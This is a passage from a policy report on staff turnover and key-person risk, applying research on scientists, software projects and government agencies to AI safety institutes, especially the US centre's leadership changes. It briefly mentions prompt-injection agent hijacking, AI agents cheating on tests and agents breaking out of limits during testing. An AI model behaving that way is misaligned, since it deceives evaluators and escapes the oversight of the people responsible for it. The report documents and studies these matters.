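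In the study of stars, by contrast, the closeness of the collaboration made little difference. The economists suggest that ideas may flow from a star to lesser colleagues regardless of how often they work together. Seniority also mattered among inventors. Survivors lost more when the dead inventor had been in a higher earnings group, and showed no clear loss when that person had earned much less than they did. But the effect remained when the two had similar earnings, so juniors losing a mentor does not fully explain it.

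People who build up this capital together may be able to take it with them if they move together. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, studied American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Those who had depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards. But inventors who had worked together often moved to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive.

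### When outsiders take over

A scientist's death can benefit a field even when it harms the scientist's closest colleagues. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin returned to the life sciences with a larger sample of 452 eminent scientists who had died while still active, and this time followed fields as well as co-authors. They used software to find all the articles closely related to the papers each scientist had led in the last five years of life, based on titles, abstracts and subject headings. Each group of articles formed a small subfield, which they compared with the subfields of similar scientists who had not died.

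The star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while other researchers published 8.6% more. Total output rose by 5.2%, but this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The estimate is positive despite the collaborators' larger percentage decline because they had written only about 11% of the papers in these subfields. Both effects grew over time, and within five years the other researchers' additional papers fully made up for the collaborators' decline.

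These totals exclude the star's own papers, both before and after the death. They show how other people responded, but not that the field produced more than it would have if the star had lived.

The newcomers' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. They dealt with the subfield's central topics but drew on more recent science and mostly did not build on the star's work. Many of the newcomers came from other fields. The economists found little sign that living stars had used their control of funding or journals to keep outsiders out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. Newcomers play a similar role in March's simulation.

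After some stars died, few outsiders entered their fields. There is suggestive evidence that entry was weaker where a field relied on a narrow set of techniques, where the star's collaborators formed a tight network, or where those collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding and publication. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure, such as particle physics, where a few huge teams share very expensive equipment.

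Whether a departure is a loss or a gain therefore depends partly on whose output one measures. Former collaborators lose ideas and a working relationship, and the field gains only if other capable people are free to take up the problem. In biomedical research, thousands of scientists already had laboratories and could read the star's papers. An organisation doing secret or highly specialised work has far fewer potential successors and must usually recruit them before they can begin.

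### Software projects

Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, should be easier for outsiders to take over. The public record of every change also lets researchers estimate who knows which part of a project. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), Guilherme Avelino and colleagues did this for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They identified each file's main authors by checking who had created it and who had changed it since. They then removed developers one at a time, starting with the main author of the most files, until more than half of the files had no main author left. The number removed was the project's truck factor.

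The estimated truck factor, the number of developers whose departure would stall a project, was one or two for 65% of the projects studied. Developers from 67 projects answered a survey about the results. In 84% of the usable answers, they agreed at least partly that the method had identified the main developers, but in only 53% did they agree at least partly with the truck factor itself. The method is therefore better at finding important people than at predicting what would happen without them. Edit history is an imperfect measure of knowledge, because someone who has never edited a file may understand it, and its author may have forgotten how it works.

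*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino et al., 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects and found that 315 (16%) had at some point lost all the developers who made up their truck factor. New main developers took over 128 of these (41%). About one in ten projects in the whole sample lost its main developers and did not find new ones.

The new maintainers mostly stepped in because they used the software themselves. The main obstacles included a lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the official copy. So even when all the code was public, a willing successor could struggle to take over because a departed developer still controlled access.

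These figures cannot show how often a departure causes a project to end. Some developers probably left because their software was finished or a better alternative had appeared, and those projects might have ended anyway. Popular projects also have many users who could become maintainers, so a survival rate of 41% may be optimistic for an obscure program that only one organisation uses.

### Shipyards and aircraft factories

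Studies of manufacturing have examined how quickly an organisation loses knowledge when it stops practising. Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated that wartime shipyards kept about 75% of their stock of knowledge from one month to the next. Thompson's estimates of forgetting are much lower, so the implied loss of about 25% a month is best treated as an upper limit.

In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Lanier Benkard studied a more complex product, the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar airliner, using records of the labour needed to build each one. Labour per aircraft rose again after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, although learning alone should have kept reducing it. Benkard estimated that the company kept about 96% of its experience from one month to the next. The table applies both estimates to an organisation that gains no new experience.

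| Months without new experience | Knowledge left at 75% a month (Argote and colleagues) | Knowledge left at 96% a month (Benkard) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 88% |
| 6 | 18% | 78% |
| 12 | 3% | 61% |

A gap this wide rules out any general rate of forgetting. The role of staff turnover differed too. In the shipyards, Argote and her colleagues could not explain the loss by turnover, perhaps because managers had divided the work into simple, standard jobs that newcomers could learn quickly. Aircraft assembly took more skill, and Benkard thought turnover among Lockheed's workers was an important part of the explanation.

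He also found that experience with one version of the TriStar carried over only partly to the next. A company that changed its product could therefore lose some of the value of its experience, even if it kept the same workers.

### Lost methods and lost staff in government

Governments have sometimes lost the ability to make something they had made before. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried on American submarines. The United States produced it in the 1980s and needed more in the 2000s to refurbish old warheads. In a March 2009 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that officials had kept few records of the production process. Almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The agency responsible spent $69 million solving the production problems, and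 the warhead programme fell behind schedule.

Better records might not have been enough. According to *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, engineers re-created the old process but could not at first make a satisfactory product. They eventually found that the process depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients, and that modern purification removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or mentioned it in an exit interview.

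The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put in writing. They drew on interviews with weapons designers and the history of several countries' bomb programmes. The Soviet Union had detailed intelligence from inside the American project, and Britain had scientists who had worked on it, but both still needed years to build a bomb. If written information were enough, later programmes should have been much easier than the first. Designers described relying on judgement gained through long practice and nuclear tests.

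MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a country stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, and no new generation learned the craft, it could partly "uninvent" them and would have to invent them again. Their historical evidence is hard to interpret because a bomb programme also needs uranium or plutonium and huge factories, which take years to build however much the scientists know. Weapons designers also had an incentive to present their skills as irreplaceable while their laboratories faced cuts and an end to testing. Fogbank is stronger evidence on this point because the United States already had the money, the factories and a working product to copy.

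Fogbank's makers left gradually, but two research agencies in the US Department of Agriculture lost much of their staff almost at once. The Economic Research Service publishes studies of farming and food, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture awards research grants. In 2019 the department moved most of their posts from Washington to Kansas City, and most of the employees told to relocate left the agencies instead.

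GAO's *Agency Relocations* (December 2022) reported that a research service and a grant agency both became smaller and less productive after relocating. The research service published fewer of its main reports, and the grant agency took longer to process awards. About two years later, both had largely recovered in size and productivity, but most of their employees were new and had less experience at the agency than the people they had replaced.

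This evidence is useful because it concerns small expert agencies that lost staff for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. It suggests that an established agency can rebuild its normal output within a few years if it keeps its budget, its mandate and the right to hire. It is less informative about the quality of that output, because a routine update and an original analysis that only a veteran could have written each count as one report. The pandemic also began a few months after the move, and GAO had no matched agencies to separate the two effects.

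The costs of ordinary staff turnover are harder to see. *Moving On* (2019), from the British think tank the Institute for Government, estimates that high turnover costs the British civil service between £36 million and £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. The estimate is calculated from assumed costs per departure, so it is not a measured effect like those for scientists and inventors. It also leaves out the cost of projects that go wrong because their leaders keep changing, which could easily be larger. Many of the officials had moved to another government post, so the government kept their general skills, but their old teams lost their knowledge of a particular policy.

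### Applying the findings to small evaluation teams

The finding most likely to apply to AI safety bodies is that losing an expert mainly harms that person's close collaborators. Economists found this among scientists and ordinary inventors, in two countries and in very different periods. If an institute with 100 technical staff loses an elicitation specialist, most of its researchers may work as well as before while the three people who tested models with her struggle. The loss may be clearer in that team's work than in the institute's total output. In a body of ten people, the close collaborators may be almost the whole staff.

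Losing an expert will probably affect model testing on a different timescale than research or patenting. Star scientists' co-authors took years to show a clear decline, partly because research and grants are slow. Jaravel and colleagues found that losing a co-inventor had an earlier effect in technologies with faster patenting, though the effect still lasted. An evaluation takes weeks, so a weakened team might notice the loss within a few tests. The loss may also be smaller in a young institute, because collaborators have had less time to learn about one another and some of their knowledge of particular models will soon be obsolete. The percentages measured for patents and papers therefore cannot be used to forecast the effect on model testing.

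The gain from outsiders entering a field after its leading scientist dies is less likely to carry over to confidential evaluations. A biologist could enter such a field without anyone's permission, but a tester needs access to the model and, for some subjects, a security clearance. Public tools are more like the open-source projects, and researchers elsewhere could keep developing software such as Inspect if its main authors left.

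Rates of forgetting measured in shipyards and aircraft factories are too uncertain to apply to AI safety work. Benkard's finding about successive versions of an aircraft may be more useful, because testers face a similar problem whenever a new model behaves differently from the last.

Fogbank is relevant even to methods that last only months, because testers often need to compare a new model with one they tested a year earlier. Suppose the old test let an agent retry a failed command, and a new engineer removes this feature because it looks like a mistake. The new model could then score lower than the earlier one even if it is just as capable. Saved code would help the team find the cause, but only if someone suspected the test and knew where to look.

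The Agriculture Department agencies are the closest parallel to a government institute that loses many people at once, and their recovery is encouraging. But they had two years to recover because farm statistics and grant procedures change slowly. In two years, an AI institute would have several generations of models to test, and its new staff would have to learn methods that were still changing. It could regain its former size and number of reports and still be further behind AI companies than when the departures began.

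## Counts and surveys of the AI safety workforce

An organisation suffers more from losing an expert when few other people could do the job, as is the case in AI safety. An independent count from September 2025 found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and about 500 in governance and other non-technical work. The corresponding estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

The compiler searched for organisations that focus on AI safety, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated the number of staff at each from its website. For broad policy institutes, the compiler had to guess what share of the staff worked on AI safety. The final lists had 68 active technical groups and 45 non-technical ones.

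Some entries conflict with figures from the organisations or their staff. The list gave the UK institute 50 technical staff, but the institute claims more than 100. It gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, 10 people, but one of the centre's researchers put the number at about 18. The list also overcounted in places. It gave a Cambridge centre 25 people, but an employee thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. One organisation appeared twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. Chinese groups were missing, as were academics and company researchers who work on safety without using the label.

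The technical figure of 600 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and a true number of 1,200 would not be surprising. Growth in conference papers also suggests an undercount. The number of safety papers accepted each year by selective machine-learning conferences rose more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, according to a count that used software to classify them. The staff count implies growth of about 21% a year, which would less than quadruple the workforce over the same period. Some of the gap must come from researchers publishing more and adopting a fashionable term, but many of the people writing these papers probably work outside the organisations on the list.

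### Many trainees, few senior researchers

A larger field doesn't necessarily make a senior tester easier to replace. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people may finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, more than the whole field employed in the 2025 count. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the trainees are capable, but employers are mainly short of people who can supervise them.

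MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed team leads, founders and hiring managers, and its main finding was that employers have too few experienced staff. They therefore look for recruits who can work without much guidance, and turn away juniors whom a senior colleague could have trained. The interviewer described the results as impressions, not a quantitative study, and spoke to fewer governance employers than technical ones. MATS supplies researchers, so it has an interest in the demand for them, but it would gain more from reporting a shortage of juniors, which makes its finding about seniors more credible.

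Security clearance further narrows the pool. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, the institute can hire almost any nationality for technical roles, and only some roles need vetting. For those roles, the basic clearance levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten or more. An American who is the obvious successor to a departing specialist might be able to start work but have to wait years for full clearance.

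### Staff and budgets of the two institutes

The US centre has a very small budget. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress wrote that the previous year's budget gave $1.85 billion to NIST, the centre's parent agency. Of that, $55 million was for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for the centre. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's operational budget at $15 million. The two figures may cover different periods or funding sources, but the $10 million figure is better documented because it refers to a specific appropriation.

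FedScoop reported in July 2026 that Representative Jay Obernolte had proposed an amendment to raise the centre's funding to $100 million, and had then withdrawn it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have supported the amendment.

The centre's staff numbers are harder to establish. The 2025 field count listed 10 people, all under governance, but this was an outsider's estimate. The budget sets a rough ceiling. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing or travel. However, some people who do the centre's work may not be on its payroll. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to join through guest researcher arrangements as well as ordinary federal hiring. A guest whose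 university pays her salary could be essential to an evaluation but missing from a count of employees.

Britain's AI Security Institute receives £66 million per financial year (about $88 million), according to its *About* page, which is almost nine times the American appropriation. Press reports also mention £240 million and £360 million, but those totals presumably cover several years. The institute also has priority access to government supercomputers.

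Reports of the British institute's size seem to conflict. In May 2026 the New York Times article in The Indian Express gave it "roughly 100 employees". Two months later its parent department, DSIT (2026), reported that it had grown to more than 100 technical staff, and a Bloomberg columnist used the same figure in Mint in September. The newspaper probably mistook the number of technical staff for the total. The institute lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately from its "100+ technical staff", so its total must be higher. If it has one non-technical employee for every two technical ones, the ratio assumed in the 2025 field count, it employs about 150 people. The institute also uses secondments and consulting contracts, which could make one count differ from another.

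The institute has clearly grown. In 2023 ministers told Parliament that the taskforce that became the institute had 14 researchers, according to Parallel Parliament. Staff numbers will be harder to track now, because the government announced in July 2026 that it would break up DSIT. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that responsibility for AI policy was moving to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and the government's website now lists the institute there. Its staff will appear in a different department's accounts, so a break in the figures may reflect the new accounts rather than a real change in staffing.

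### Safety teams at the developers

Even rough numbers are scarce for the companies. The 2025 field count listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta's new superintelligence group. It also listed ten governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic, which shows how incomplete the list was. These are estimates from public web pages, not company figures.

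Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reached a similar order of magnitude. She wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred at most, but called the underlying estimate rough.

A more precise count would need a definition of safety work. An engineer who builds a filter to stop a chatbot giving advice on nerve agents is doing safety work, but her employer may class her as a product engineer. A colleague who trains the model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company that wants to look responsible can therefore report more safety staff than a critic would count. For key-person dependence, the total matters less than the number of people who can do a particular job, such as deciding whether a new model has crossed a threshold in the company's safety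 framework.

### Pay

The published figures describe different kinds of job and leave out different things, so the table lists the omissions too.

| Post or group | Annual pay | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute staff below senior leadership | up to £145,000 (about $195,000) | employer's pension contribution |
| Median employee across DSIT, 2025–26 | £61,431 | employer's pension contribution |
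| Highest-paid employee in DSIT, 2025–26 | £312,000 | employer's pension contribution |
| OpenAI's head of preparedness, advertised in December 2025 | $555,000 | shares in the company |

The OpenAI figure comes from *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025). It is about 2.8 times the British maximum, but the OpenAI job involves running a function, and the British maximum doesn't apply to senior leaders. DSIT does not identify the person who earned £312,000 or say whether they worked at the institute. Thirteen of the department's employees earned more than its highest-paid director, so the civil service can pay a few people well above its normal scale.

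Institute staff are well paid by British government standards. A tester on £145,000 earns more than twice the department's median pay. The institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary to pensions, although technical staff receive part of their pay as an allowance outside that base.

Shares make the pay gap with industry much wider than these salaries suggest. Many of the institute's staff gave up packages worth millions of dollars, according to the New York Times article. The institute's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, sold his early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was reportedly heading for $900 billion. At that price, shares worth $10,000 in early 2023 would be worth about $2.25 million, ignoring dilution from newly issued shares. No government salary could match that, so a public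 body has to give specialists other reasons to stay, such as its mission or access to unreleased models.

### Who stays, and for how long

No AI safety institute or developer safety team appears to publish its turnover. Outsiders can't work it out from headcount, because changes in headcount show only the difference between arrivals and departures. A testing body that grows from 80 to 100 people in a year might have hired 20 and lost nobody, or hired 40 and lost 20, which would be a turnover of about 22% (20 leavers divided by an average staff of 90). Vacancies are just as ambiguous. When the UK institute's careers page listed no open technical roles, an outsider could not tell whether everyone had stayed or hiring had stopped.

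Growth figures give some indication of how experienced people are, both across the field and at the UK institute. If the technical field did double between 2022 and 2025, at least half of the people in it had been there for less than three years, and any departures would raise that share.

Most existing retention figures do not measure whether people stay with an employer. MATS, a training programme, reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but this measures entry into the field. A participant who joined the UK institute and left for Anthropic after eight months would still count towards the 80%. The figure is also self-reported, and other programmes may do worse because MATS is more selective and prestigious than most.

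Investors and recruiters sometimes estimate how long companies keep their staff by following people's online career profiles. They may have a commercial interest in the result, since investors can own shares in the companies they rank and recruiters earn money when people move. The method also works badly for safety teams:

- Many profiles carry a general title such as "member of technical staff", so the analyst has to guess who works on safety from past jobs or publications.
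- Someone who moves from a safety team to a product team still counts as retained, because the employer is the same.
- People update their profiles late, or leave out short jobs.

Job advertisements have similar problems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to identify American advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026 for people who build AI systems. CSET first had to distinguish those jobs from ones that only use AI tools or that AI might change. Separating safety work from other AI development would be even harder, and advertisements show what employers want but not whether the people they hire stay.

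Former employees are another source of figures. For instance, the claim that half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff left in 2024 came from one former employee, not from company records.

Governments could easily provide better counts. In July 2024, a member of Parliament asked how many people worked at the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, another British government AI team. About five weeks later, the minister replied that it had 43 full-time equivalents out of a planned 70 (Clark, 2024, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*). Answering evidently raised no security problem, and nothing obvious prevents a similar question about how many testers left the AI Security Institute last year.

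### How few people the work depends on

The 2025 field count classed only three organisations as mainly evaluators of AI models: the UK institute with 50 people, the American non-profit METR with 31, and Apollo Research, based in London, with 19. Half of these 100 people worked at the UK institute. Even if the true total is two or three times as high, an institute would have few places to find an experienced replacement, and hiring one would leave a gap at another safety organisation. More than half of the 70 groups on the technical list had five people or fewer, so one resignation at any of these small groups would remove at least a fifth of its staff.

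Evidence from inside the institutes is fragmentary. When the New York Times visited the UK institute in 2026, a team of four under a 25-year-old red-team leader was working on extracting anthrax instructions from a chatbot. It is unclear from this how many of their colleagues could have done the same. Jade Leung is both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, so her resignation could leave two posts empty and remove a direct link between the testers and Downing Street.

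An outsider could learn a little more from public records. Researchers could estimate the truck factor of Inspect, the institute's public testing software, as Avelino and colleagues did for other projects. They could also count how often the same names lead published evaluations. But author lists don't show who did the difficult part, and the institute keeps much of its research private. To judge how exposed a safety body is, an outsider would need four numbers from the body itself:

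- how many people left in the past year, and the average number employed, separately for technical staff and leaders;
- how long current staff have been there, including the share with less than a year's service;
- for each main type of evaluation, how many people could lead one without help;
- how long the body takes to replace a specialist, from resignation to the successor's first independent test.

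The third number matters most and is the hardest to obtain, because managers would have to judge who can lead a test. It is also the most sensitive, because a hostile government or a recruiter would like to know if only one person in Britain can run a certain biological evaluation. A body could reasonably give the details to a parliamentary committee in private and publish only whether every type of evaluation has at least two people who can lead it. Publishing turnover and length of service would carry much less risk, especially for an institute with more than 100 technical staff, where a percentage would not identify anyone.

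## The US centre: dismissals, short tenures and acting leadership

The US centre publishes no turnover figures, but reporters and members of Congress have followed its leadership closely. Three people left its top post between February 2025 and July 2026, one of them within days of his appointment, and an acting head has run it since. The centre has changed its name twice. In June 2026 White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. A drop in its public output could therefore come from lost expertise, political direction or a small budget.

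### Threatened dismissals and a new mandate in 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, who directed what was then the US AI Safety Institute, announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving. The director of NIST, its parent agency, had stepped down a few weeks earlier, so both bodies lacked a permanent leader when the Trump administration began to cut the federal workforce. On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported a plan to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, explained that the plan targeted people on probation, typically the first year of a federal job. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new, and Meyer thought the cuts might end it.

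It is unclear how many of the institute's own staff lost their jobs. The February reports described planned dismissals, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have published a breakdown afterwards. Enough testers stayed or arrived for the centre to publish an evaluation of several DeepSeek models at the end of September. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) mentions later departures from the centre but gives no number, names or roles, so the loss of senior technical staff remains unmeasured.

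The institute's publications seem to have paused. In the months before Kelly left, it published two joint pre-deployment tests with its British counterpart and a second draft of its guidelines. In January 2025 it published a study of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The next item on NIST's list of the centre's publications refers to the White House's AI Action Plan, which came out on 23 July, so the list has a gap of at least six months. The list omits at least one later evaluation, so it may also omit something from early 2025. If the gap is real, it could have several causes: the institute had no director, many of its staff had reason to expect dismissal, and the new administration had not yet decided what the institute was for.

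Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the Commerce Department's announcement. The centre became industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing, with the task of leading unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities. The Action Plan then added evaluations of Chinese models to its tasks, including for censorship and alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

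Testing continued under the new name. According to CAISI, the centre evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025, the month Moonshot released it. Slides from NIST (2026) show that by the following March the centre had also released draft guidelines on automated evaluations and research on how AI agents cheat in tests. The new mandate had a clearer effect on what the centre published than on its technical ability. The joint tests of 2024 had covered American models before their release, whereas the full evaluations published after the renaming covered Chinese models.

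### Burns, Fall and Raman

The centre appears to have had no permanent director from Kelly's exit until April 2026, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. He left within days, and accounts of his departure differ. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, cited a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions.

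The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported on 23 April that Burns had not fully started and was still going through onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The site corrected an earlier version, which had said that Burns would leave the centre. In most later accounts, he served four days. Both versions could be true if he went through onboarding during his first days in the job.

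The dispute makes little difference to what the centre lost, because Burns could not have acquired much institutional memory in four days. The centre lost what he would have contributed later, including his knowledge of how two leading developers work. His removal may also have discouraged other candidates from Anthropic, which would be a serious problem in a field with so few experienced people.

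Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned on 20 July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said that his appointment "was always intended to be temporary" and that the search for a successor had been going on for several weeks. However, Commerce's April statement called Fall the centre's next director, praised the scientific leadership he would bring and mentioned no time limit. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited public reporting that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns. Commerce gave no reason for the resignation, so it is unclear whether Fall's term ended as planned.

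Arvind Raman became acting head while continuing to direct NIST, a job he had held only since 30 June. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* points out that this gave one person two demanding jobs. His authority over the rest of NIST could also help the centre if it needs to borrow staff. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. Raman was still acting head on 8 November, and no successor appears to have been named by the start of December.

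In September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. By 12 October the centre had changed its name for the second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Little else seems to have changed. The duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely follow those that Lutnick set in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

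| Period | Head of the centre | Examples of public output |
|---|---|---|
| Until February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | Two joint tests with the UK institute, draft guidelines, agent-hijacking study |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | No permanent director | Evaluations of DeepSeek models and Kimi K2 Thinking, several guidance documents |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns, for about four days | None known |
| April to July 2026 | Chris Fall | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, agreements with three more developers, assessment of GLM-5.2 |
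| Since 20 July 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting | Joint assessment of Kimi K3, guidance on AI incidents |

Work begun under one head is often published under the next, so the table cannot show what each head contributed. But the centre published a good deal while it had no permanent director, which suggests that its tests did not depend on having one.

### Who ordered the halt in public reports

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The order gave the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

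A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources but named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials were worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. They expected the centre to continue its internal evaluations and its work with other agencies.

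The halt therefore probably resulted from an order rather than from resignations. Many of the articles about it trace back to the Journal, so the evidence is weaker than their number suggests. No written instruction is public. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the order, telling the Journal in a general statement that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June, although the Associated Press account dates the first questions from Congress to August. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role but asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", because outside researchers and companies build on its findings. Secrecy is reasonable when a report would show attackers how to get past a model's safeguards, but it is harder to justify for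 general scores or for warnings about models that anyone can download.

The order was also a poor way to preserve experience. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. CISA and the NSA did have some relevant experience, because both belonged to the centre's taskforce of national security experts.

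### What the centre published afterwards

The centre published some reports despite the halt. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Chinese model, is dated 8 July on its cover but gives the company's market value as of 17 July, so the centre must have released it at least five weeks after officials reportedly ordered the halt. On 23 July the centre and the British institute published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which they updated on 12 August. Either the order covered only American models, or officials made exceptions.

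The GLM-5.2 assessment includes results for American models, so the public could still learn something about them, although only as a comparison for a Chinese model. In one test, models try to turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

In his letter of 13 August, Khanna complained that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 assessment supports his complaint. It has chapters on general ability, cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but none on political content. The centre had covered political content in its work on DeepSeek, and the administration's own Action Plan asked for such evaluations. The specialists who ran those tests might have left, officials might have ruled the subject out, or a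 small team might have dropped it to save time, but the omission alone doesn't show which.

By November the Associated Press had reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That description is too broad for the whole period since June, but it fits the autumn better. As of mid-November, NIST's list of AI news included no assessment of an individual model by the centre after its assessment of Kimi K3. The centre did publish guidance in October on what developers should do when an AI agent breaks out of its limits during training or testing. It wrote the guidance with the NSA and CISA and drew on its own secure tests of frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

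### Agreements and unpublished tests

The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST figures relayed by The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*, but it had not published most of them. Its agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added to continuing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Later in May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the three new agreements without explaining why.

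The centre evidently kept its access to American models after the page was deleted. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, testers used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, an option the public does not have. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, cites two people familiar with the centre who said in July that it was still testing frontier models.

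Anthropic also described some of this unpublished work. That summer the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company's new models because of their hacking ability, and lifted them after about two weeks. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), Anthropic said that the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The statement is good evidence that the tests took place but weaker evidence of what they found, because Anthropic wanted to sell the models and outsiders had no report from the centre to compare with the company's summary.

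The tests seem to have had little effect on the government's decisions. Fall's office apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline, and Fall received a briefing on its capabilities, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The centre's influence on developers is also hard to see. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The centre may have found fewer, tested different things or kept its findings confidential.

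### Continuity below the director

Several people below the director kept the work going. Andrew Kane, the chief of staff, introduced the centre's work in NIST's presentation of March 2026, when it had no permanent director. Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was its head of AI safety in July 2026, and Transformer described the centre's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. Other staff published work under their own names, including Keller, Steed, Bergman and their colleagues on the Applied Systems team, who listed open questions about how to measure AI systems.

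The guidance on AI incidents shows that a project can outlast changes in leadership. The Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to add AI to its procedures for handling computer incidents. On 14 May 2026, a few weeks after Fall's appointment, Peter Cihon of the centre and M S Raunak of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory set out the problem at a workshop, in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). Although Fall resigned two months later, Raman took over and the centre changed its name, the guidance came out in October. In November, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST followed it with a plan for further work and a report on the workshop, which had drawn more than 400 participants.

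This is partly because the project did not belong to the centre alone. If Cihon had left, Raunak would still have known what the workshop was for, and he worked in a part of NIST that the disputes over the centre's leadership did not directly affect. NIST also had a written instruction from the White House, which gave every new head a reason to continue. A confidential evaluation of a developer's model has less of both advantages, because fewer people may see the results and the developer can withdraw its cooperation.

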